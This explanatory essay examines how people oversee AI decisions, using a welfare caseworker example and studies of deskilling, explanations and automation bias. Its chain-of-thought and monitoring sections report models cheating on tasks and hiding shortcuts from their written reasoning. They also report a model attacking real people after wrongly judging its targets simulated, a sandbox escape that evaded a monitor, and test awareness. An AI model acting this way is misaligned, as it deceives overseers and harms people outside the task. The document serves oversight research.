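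Suppose first that a caseworker decides a claim with AI advice. The software summarises the file and recommends stopping the payment, but the payment continues until the caseworker has studied the evidence and written a decision. The caseworker determines the claim, but possibly nobody oversees the software, because the caseworker may disregard a bad summary without telling anyone, and the next caseworker will get one just like it. Here, determination without oversight serves the caseworker's agency, but it serves the claimant's only if the caseworker phones her and learns about the hospital.

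If the caseworker only has to sign off, the software drafts the decision and the caseworker's signature puts it into effect. The caseworker has the same causal role as before, since nothing happens without the signature, but now starts from a finished decision and needs a reason to reopen it. A caseworker who reopens the file when necessary can still determine the claim. If the caseworker signs everything, there is neither determination nor oversight, and the arrangement serves nobody's agency. It may still benefit the claimant, because her payments continue while her file waits in the queue.

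Under a third arrangement, the payment stops automatically after ten days unless the official vetoes the decision. A caseworker with the training and time to check the files is an overseer and determines the claims in which they use the veto, while the software determines the rest. If the office writes to the claimant about the deadline on the first day, and any reply from her pauses it until someone has read the reply, she can also delay the cutoff herself. She also has the one fact that matters to her claim. Being notified and able to pause the process would probably do more for her agency than a caseworker's signature on a file she never sees.

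Finally, officials could set rules in advance and audit the results. Baum and colleagues suggest what such rules should contain when the system is an AI agent. The rules would state the purpose (supporting people who are too ill to work), the limits (no searching of claimants' social media), the considerations that matter in unclear cases (a gap in the records is not evidence of recovery) and the conditions for handing a case to a human (any fluctuating illness). Auditors would examine a sample of decisions each month, and officials would revise the rules. This can be very good oversight, and may protect claimants better than an official who hurriedly signs off each decision, but no human determines the claims that the system does not hand over. It serves the agency of the officials who write the rules, and the public's as well if the rules are published and parliament can change them. The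 claimant might have influenced the rules as a voter or through a disability organisation, but she has no say in her own case.

An office could also have both practices and still leave the claimant out. A conscientious caseworker decides every claim and a supervisor audits the software, but nobody contacts her, gives her reasons or lets her appeal. Her absence makes a correct decision less likely, because she knows about the hospital and they don't. She has grounds for complaint even if the decision is correct, because she can't prepare for it or challenge it. She needs notice, reasons and a chance to reply before the money stops, and more human involvement inside the office won't provide them.

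### Does judgement weaken with disuse?

All these arrangements assume that officials can judge a claim. If working with AI erodes that ability, an office could keep its procedures but still gradually lose the agency they depend on.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for growths that may become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% of 795 examinations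 to 22.4% of 648.

The study was observational and covered short periods in one country. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but the review treats the finding as an early signal. It found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and had a more reassuring result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, who each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

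| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Six doctors found fewer polyps than before, five found more and two stayed about the same.

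This evidence against lost skill is weaker than it may appear. For the experienced doctors, the trial's margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout the trial, so ordinary practice could have masked a loss. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. The trial also counted polyps by estimated size, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas.

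The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their performance without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They mention earlier research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking it, so the doctors may have lost a habit of searching rather than an ability. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not fall after doctors began using AI, though improvement with experience could again have hidden a decline.

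Even a temporary loss of doctors' independent judgement would matter for oversight. A hospital needs that judgement while the AI is in use, because that is when the AI makes mistakes or goes down. Doctors would recover it if the AI were removed, but that helps little when nobody plans to remove it.

It is uncertain how far this applies to caseworkers. Spotting a polyp is a visual search, while judging a disability claim involves interpreting evidence and applying a standard. Caseworkers might keep the ability to judge claims longer, but its loss might also be harder to notice because they have no laboratory results to check their decisions against.

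If the problem is lack of practice, changing the order of work may help. *Who is controlling whom?* proposes reversing the usual roles, so that a human decides and an AI system checks the decision. The caseworker would then judge every file and still have help catching errors. Six caseworkers can't do that for ten thousand files a month, but the office could withhold the software's recommendation from a random one in twenty of the files they do handle. This would keep them in practice and show whether their unaided decisions were getting worse.

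## What an overseer can know about a complex system

A caseworker with sound judgement still needs to know enough about the software to tell when it is wrong. This was easier when programmers wrote the rules of benefits software by hand, because someone could look up the rule that had stopped a payment. A modern AI model may have no such rule.

### Why modern systems are hard to know

Developers write a modern model's training procedure, not its behaviour. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs resemble the examples or earn high scores, and the developers then have to study the result much as an outsider would. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, has a section headed "Intellect we don't fully understand".

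Researchers can partly see what happens inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps one of Anthropic's models took to reach particular answers. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were much shorter than a disability file.

A language model's outputs also vary, because it usually picks each word partly at random. The same file can produce a recommendation to stop a payment on Monday and one to continue it on Tuesday. A caseworker who saw only Monday's result would have no reason to suspect that the case was borderline.

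An office's knowledge of its software can also go out of date. Gaube and colleagues list drift, in which a model's performance changes over time, and dependencies between systems among the main challenges for oversight. The software may work well until the office redesigns its medical form or the supplier replaces the underlying model.

When AI systems rely on each other's outputs, errors accumulate and become harder to see. Suppose one model transcribes a claimant's phone call, another summarises the file, and a third recommends a decision. If each is right in 95 cases out of 100 and their errors are independent, all three are right in about 86. The caseworker sees only a fluent recommendation based on a tidy summary, and cannot tell from the screen that the transcript left out the word "not".

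### How it works, when it fails, and whether it is right

People who complain that AI is a "black box" may mean that they don't know how it works, when it fails, or whether a particular output is right. A person can know any one of these without knowing the others. Most people don't know how a pocket calculator works, but they can tell it is wrong if it gives 65 for 7 times 8.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Seeing the model's formula helped participants predict its estimates when the formula was short, but it made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

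Knowing when a system tends to fail is more useful to an overseer than knowing how often it fails. Suppose the benefit software recommends stopping 200 payments in a month, and 20 of these recommendations are wrong. Knowing that the software is 90% accurate doesn't help the caseworker identify them. But if the office knows that 15 of the errors usually fall among the 40 claimants with fluctuating illnesses, a caseworker who studies those 40 files closely can find three quarters of the errors by reading a fifth of the files. To find the other five, somebody has to check individual recommendations using evidence about the claimants rather than about the software.

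What an overseer needs to know therefore depends on the job. A caseworker who can stop a single wrong decision needs to be able to judge that output, while a supervisor who reads the monthly figures needs to know when the software fails and for whom. Neither has much use for a diagram of the model's internals. The EU's AI Act seems consistent with this, since nothing it expects overseers to understand requires a theory of how the model computes. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* nevertheless criticises the Act for relying on problematic assumptions about what overseers can know.

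Understanding how a system works matters most when conditions change, because a record of past failures covers only past conditions. Only someone who knew that the wolf classifier relied on snow could have predicted its mistakes with huskies. This is a strong reason for developers and investigators to study how a model works, but not a reason to expect caseworkers to do so during their casework.

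### Do explanations help?

A common remedy for opacity is to have the system explain its output, for example by highlighting the facts that counted most or writing a paragraph defending its recommendation. An explanation is useful for oversight if it helps people reject wrong outputs while still accepting right ones. If it leads people to accept more of both, it may only have made them more trusting.

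In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model whose answers were sometimes wrong. Participants relied more on both correct and incorrect answers when these came with explanations. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

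In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025), participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Their estimates were generally too high, and longer explanations made them more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal measure of confidence made the estimates more accurate. An overseer may therefore benefit more from an accurate statement of the model's uncertainty than from a longer explanation.

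Professionals also seem to be misled by faulty AI advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73% without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model, which, for example, diagnosed pneumonia too readily in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. Adding images that showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but this improvement could be due to chance. The images highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, which was supposed to expose the bias.

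Explanations can help when they make an AI's answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. Fok and Weld (2024) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve people's decisions only insofar as they let people verify the AI's advice.

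This fits the finding about sources, and it suggests that the benefit software should link to the page of the file that records the missed review. The caseworker can open that page and see that nobody asked the claimant why she missed it. A paragraph about why she has probably recovered would be more persuasive but harder to check. None of these experiments involved benefit claims, and people solving mazes have much less at stake than caseworkers, so the effects may not be the same size in benefit work.

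Explanations may also be false, which is a more basic weakness. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside a model as it added 36 and 59 and found two parallel processes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The model had learned to add and had separately learned how people describe adding, so its false explanation wasn't necessarily deceptive.

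### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text seems to be a better source of information about how a model reached its answer than an explanation given afterwards, because the model uses it to produce the answer. If the benefit software writes "missed review, so the condition has probably improved" halfway through a file, a caseworker can spot the bad inference even if the final recommendation leaves it out.

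A model's written reasoning can be very informative to an overseer. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used one language model to look for signs that another was cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, which is encouraging for human overseers, who will increasingly check systems that are better at the task than they are. The reasoning is most valuable when the action looks ordinary, but the overseer then has little other evidence. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

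A model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was B. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, but the method is still good because it compares the stated reasons with a cause the researchers planted. The welfare office could run a similar test by changing only the claimant's postcode and, if the recommendation changed, checking whether the reasoning mentioned the postcode.

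A model's reasoning can also mention what mattered and still mislead. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model's reasoning often concluded, without good grounds, that the targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Reading that the targets were simulated might well have reassured a hurried overseer.

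### Three reports from late 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The finding is good news because a model's written reasoning is more likely to reflect what it is computing if the model cannot shape that reasoning on request. Reports from Google, OpenAI and AISI that autumn were more worrying.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly, to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions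 that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An overseer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was probably growing. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. This was one small run, not part of any model Google released, and counting suspicious words is a crude measure. But the result is consistent with *CoT Monitoring*, which warns that models trained too hard against a monitor of their reasoning may keep cheating but stop writing about it. Google cited the run as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

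*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, examined what makes a model's written reasoning less informative. It tracked models' ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning, which leaves an overseer nothing to read, and their ability to control what their reasoning contains when told to, which makes the text less trustworthy. Models got better at solving problems without written reasoning as they got better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to their architecture. Their control over their reasoning could increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and with training on text that other models had written. These are among the main ways developers improve models, so the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through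 their reasoning. They call both measures imperfect proxies, since a model that can hide something may not do so.

The broadest report is AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, which draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

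AISI tested how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing any working, measuring difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Judging a disability file is a different kind of task, so this result doesn't show that a model can decide 40 minutes' worth of casework without written reasoning. But it is now clearly less safe to assume that a model has to write down its reasoning for anything difficult.

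Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this was still hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

Another test used a monitor that could see only a model's actions. The researchers told models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off the monitor in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated steps.

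In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 also considered whether it was being evaluated. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn when a system fails, because tests are informative only if the system behaves the same way in ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimated whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, it is hard to know how to adjust for the effect when reading the test results. The welfare office's test with invented files would have the same weakness if the software could tell them from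 real ones.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. For an earlier study, *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about sources of evidence including a model's behaviour, internal activity and reasoning. They concluded that current oversight as a whole depends on conditions that are likely to deteriorate unless somebody intervenes.

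Developers can train models to make their reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, in the mathematical sense that reading the reasoning should reduce uncertainty about what the model will produce. This improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less monitorable, and it also helped with models that had not been degraded. The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so it avoids the pressure that caused problems at Google.

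This is promising, but reasoning can predict an answer without having caused it. The benefit software might always write "probably recovered" before recommending that a payment stop. The phrase would then predict the recommendation perfectly, even if the claimant's postcode caused it. Such reasoning would be useful to an overseer who wants advance warning of a harmful action, but not to one who has to tell a claimant why she lost her money.

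Outsiders may also learn of a change late. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for measuring this didn't exist yet. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki and others had asked developers, in a 2025 paper, to report changes in how well people can monitor their models. OpenAI's November study, which Pachocki also co-wrote, partly meets that request.

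### A proof that nobody could read through

An overseer can sometimes know that an output is right while understanding very little about how it was produced. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). It ran to 17 million lines, which would take a person about 590 days to read at one line a second, eight hours a day. The day after the release, the people who maintain the software that checks such proofs certified it as correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

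They could do this because the proof was written in Lean, a language in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A fairly small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any breaks a rule. The kernel needs no mathematical insight, and its check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so nobody had to read Claude's reasoning or trust its motives.

People still had to check two things that the kernel could not. The first was whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, which is that every point where the zeta function equals zero has a real part of exactly one half, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. This takes only a few lines of Lean, but those lines depend on how the zeta function is defined. Lean gives an infinite sum the value 0 if it doesn't converge, so somebody who defined the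 function only by its best-known series would create zeros in vast regions where the true zeta function has none. Even a flawless proof about that function would not settle the Riemann hypothesis. Checking the statement takes expertise, but it means reading a few definitions instead of 17 million lines.

The other question was whether the checker can be trusted. A bug in the kernel might let a false step through, or the proof might rest on a hidden extra assumption. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, and people can inspect the kernel or run the proof through separately written checkers. The community had several independent checks before it certified the result. Rubinstein (2026), an outside mathematician, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that further computer checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version of the proof.

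This is close to ideal for oversight. People need to trust only one small thing, which stays the same from proof to proof and is independent of the system that produced the output. Mathematicians will also want to understand why the hypothesis is true, but they can rely on it before they do.

### Why a benefit decision has no such test

One might hope that a welfare office could work the same way, with the software submitting a proof that the payment should stop and a small, trustworthy program checking it.

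The first difficulty is writing the statement to be proved. Disability benefit is for people who are "too ill to work", and nobody can define that in a few lines that everyone accepts. For example, it is unclear whether the phrase covers someone who can manage three hours on a good day. Legislators can replace it with a points system, and a computer can then check that the points add up, but somebody still has to decide how many points a bad day is worth. Most of the work here is checking that the formal statement matches what people mean, which in mathematics is a small job at the end.

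A benefit decision is also harder to check than a proof because it starts from a file that may be wrong or incomplete, rather than from axioms that are the same for everyone. Suppose the rule is to stop the payment if the claimant missed a review without good reason, and the claimant missed it because of a hospital stay. If the file doesn't mention the stay, a checker could confirm that the software applied the rule correctly, but the decision would still be wrong. Such a decision, unlike a valid proof, can always be overturned by new facts.

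Sentencing is even harder to check. A program can confirm that a sentence lies between the legal minimum and maximum, and that the cases cited to support it exist. Within that range, a judge has to weigh the seriousness of the crime against factors such as the defendant's remorse and the effect of prison on their children. Two good judges may weigh these differently without either making an error that a third person could point to. As with disability claims, no later event can show which judge was right.

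Machine checking is still useful in these decisions because software can detect many of the things that go wrong in a welfare office, such as a sum that doesn't add up, a letter that never went out, or a deadline that fell on a public holiday. Software that reliably caught these errors would give caseworkers more time to work out what "good reason" means. But people could mistake a green tick next to "all rules applied" for approval of the whole decision.

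### AI that checks AI

Where no proof is possible, overseers can have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning, which AISI says is now typical. People can't read everything that agents write, so they read what the monitor flags. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring should detect plain mistakes as well as sabotage, and that the limits of many of these techniques are still poorly understood.

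AI can also help a person check a particular output. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to write criticisms of computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor the debate. Both studies used older models and questions with a known answer. A debate about whether someone is too ill to work might help a caseworker see both sides, but nobody could score the caseworker's decision against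 a known answer.

A monitor might let the welfare office check its software's decisions without reviewing every file. Suppose the software decides 10,000 files a month and gets 100 of them wrong. A monitor that catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct decisions would flag 95 wrong decisions and 495 correct ones, and miss only five errors. Six caseworkers could review the 590 flagged files, spending an hour and a half on each.

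The office would still need a way to know that the figure was five. Someone has to check the checker, and if a third AI does this, that AI needs checking too. With Lean, the checking ends with a small program that people can inspect. A monitor built on a language model is as opaque as the system it monitors, and if the two were trained on similar data, they may well miss the same things.

The chain can only end with tests that people carry out themselves. Caseworkers could decide a random sample of the unflagged files from scratch. If they found no errors in 200 files, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 140 errors among the 9,410 unflagged files, far more than five. Planting known errors is more efficient. If the monitor caught 95 of 100 planted errors, the office could be fairly sure that the monitor catches between 89% and 98% of errors like those.

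Planting errors in a test shows only how well a monitor catches errors like the planted ones. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AISI study in which the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of harmful actions, depending on how the researchers had prepared the test. Errors in benefit software presumably aren't attempts to get past a monitor, so the range there may be narrower. But whoever plants the errors can still plant only the kinds they have thought of.

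Some errors are also undetectable to any monitor that reads the same file as the software. If a claimant missed her review because she was in hospital, but the file doesn't mention the stay, a second or third AI will probably repeat the first one's mistake and find that she had no good reason.

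## Why people miss AI errors, and when their corrections help

Overseers can have all the evidence they need and still accept a wrong output. They can also reject a correct one, which introduces an error. Whether their corrections help on balance depends on how often they make each mistake and how often the system is wrong.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to study how people detect AI errors. The theory separates two things that a simple score combines. Sensitivity is how well an overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily they report an error, given the same evidence. A radiologist who reports every faint shadow and one who waits until they are nearly certain may be equally good at reading scans and differ only in response bias.

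### When corrections add errors

Suppose the CT software clears 10,000 head scans as free of bleeding, but it missed a bleed in 200 of them (2%). A radiologist checks every scan. Their hit rate (H), the share of wrong outputs they correct, is 70%. Their false-alarm rate (F), the share of right outputs they override, is 5%.

The radiologist finds 140 of the 200 bleeds but also overrides 5% of the 9,800 correct all-clears, reporting 490 bleeds that don't exist. Only 140 of their 630 interventions, or 22%, are warranted. If every caught error is corrected and every override of a correct output creates a new error, the total number of errors rises from 200 to 550.

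More generally, if p is the system's error rate, the overseer removes H·p errors per output and adds F·(1 − p). The number of errors falls only if

H·p > F·(1 − p),

which is the same as p > F/(H + F). For this radiologist, that is 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7%. They would improve on software that is wrong one time in ten and do worse than software that is wrong one time in fifty. The condition becomes harder to meet as systems improve. With an error rate of 0.1%, a radiologist with the same hit rate would have to override fewer than about one in 1,400 correct outputs.

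Psychologists calculate sensitivity, written d′, from the same two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 5% becomes −1.64. The radiologist's d′ is therefore about 2.17. One can picture each output as raising some suspicion in the overseer, with wrong outputs raising more on average. If suspicion follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another of equal width for wrong ones, d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The overseer intervenes when their suspicion passes a threshold, and lowering that threshold raises both H and F. To raise H without raising F, the overseer needs better information, more skill or closer attention.

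An inspector therefore has to measure both rates. If the test contains only wrong outputs, an overseer who rejects everything gets full marks.

### Weighing errors by harm

The count of 550 errors treats a false report as equal to a missed bleed, which is usually far more harmful. If a missed error does harm a and a wrongful override does harm b, the overseer reduces total harm only if

H·p·a > F·(1 − p)·b.

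With the radiologist's figures, this holds when a missed bleed is more than 3.5 times as harmful as a false report. The table shows what happens if the radiologist changes the threshold while sensitivity stays the same. In the last column, a missed bleed counts as 10 and a false report as 1.

| Threshold | Bleeds caught | False reports | Errors left | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 0 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
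| F = 5% | 140 | 490 | 550 | 1,090 |
| F = 1% | 88 | 98 | 210 | 1,218 |
| F = 0.2% | 48 | 20 | 172 | 1,540 |

To minimise the number of errors, the radiologist should intervene very rarely, and even then they remove only 28 of the 200 errors. To minimise harm, they should intervene much more readily, using the threshold that looked worst of the four when only the number of errors was counted.

Weighting errors by their harm can also make an overseer's corrections look worse. Suppose the welfare office's software recommends continuing 10,000 disability payments, and 200 of the claimants have recovered. A caseworker with the same H and F would correctly stop 140 payments and wrongly stop 490. If wrongly stopping a payment is three times as bad as wrongly continuing one, harm rises from 200 to 1,530. The office would do better without this caseworker's corrections, or if the caseworker could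 only query payments and not stop them.

That rule points to an alternative: the radiologist can request a second look at each suspicious scan instead of overriding the AI. If the second look settles the matter, the only errors left are the 60 bleeds the radiologist never suspected. This requires 630 extra checks but avoids the 490 new errors that overriding would introduce.

Real overseers can do worse than this invented one. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had falsified some of the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the falsified ratings and 10% of the correct ones. At those rates, overriding every rating they disagreed with would reduce errors only if more than about 18% of the system's ratings were wrong. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four. Noticing a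 bad rating also had little effect on the experts' own ratings, which they revised in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

Langer and colleagues point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and misses in detecting unfair outputs. One standard might require software to treat a man and a woman with identical files alike, while another might require it to make mistakes equally often for men and women. The same correction can be a hit under one standard and a false alarm under the other.

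### Why attention fades

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment prompted by wartime radar operators who missed signals on their screens. His participants watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and were asked to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of these double jumps after the first half hour.

Lisanne Bainbridge drew on this research in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She concluded that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it, yet automation gives people this job. Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator must watch long stretches of normal running and then, with little recent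 practice, deal with a situation the designers didn't foresee. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training people, because those people so rarely have to act.

AI adds a further problem, which she had partly anticipated. An organisation may install a system because the system makes better decisions than people do, and then ask those same people to spot its bad decisions. Sterz and colleagues note that this situation is typical of some areas of medical diagnosis.

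Rare errors are also easier to miss than common ones, even for someone who is paying attention. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a target among other objects. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. In follow-up experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that this happened mainly because people needed more evidence before they reported a rare target. They could still tell images with a target from images without one about as well as when targets were common.

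This is less irrational than it sounds. The table shows that when only 2% of outputs are wrong, an overseer who wants to make the fewest mistakes overall should let most of the wrong ones pass. The danger is that people make the same adjustment when a miss is far more harmful than a false alarm, as when checking luggage for bombs or head scans for bleeding.

### Following the machine, or one's own beliefs

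Unlike boredom, automation bias affects people who are actively working on a case. *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research and takes its clearest experimental estimate from a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

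| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The figures may not apply in a hospital, because the AI was simulated and a real tool that was wrong in 30% of cases would soon lose its users' trust. The comparison also combines the help from good suggestions with the damage from bad ones.

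People can also trust a system too little. A keynote summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed about three quarters of them, but on average they did no better with its help than without it, because they gave its output too little weight. The researchers called this automation neglect.

The same person can show both tendencies, depending on whether the advice agrees with what they already think. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, found that Dutch police officers trusted AI recommendations more when these confirmed their own professional judgement. This is reasonable up to a point, since two sources that agree are more likely to be right than either alone. But it is a poor habit in an overseer, who has to catch recommendations that are plausible but wrong.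 For example, if a caseworker suspects that claimants with part-time jobs are exaggerating their illnesses, and the software learned from the decisions of caseworkers who thought the same, its errors will seem to confirm the suspicion.

### Is a person with AI better than AI alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as overseers do in most of their work.

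The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered most. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (effect size 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (effect size 0.54). Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate both patterns. In identifying birds, people were 81% accurate and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

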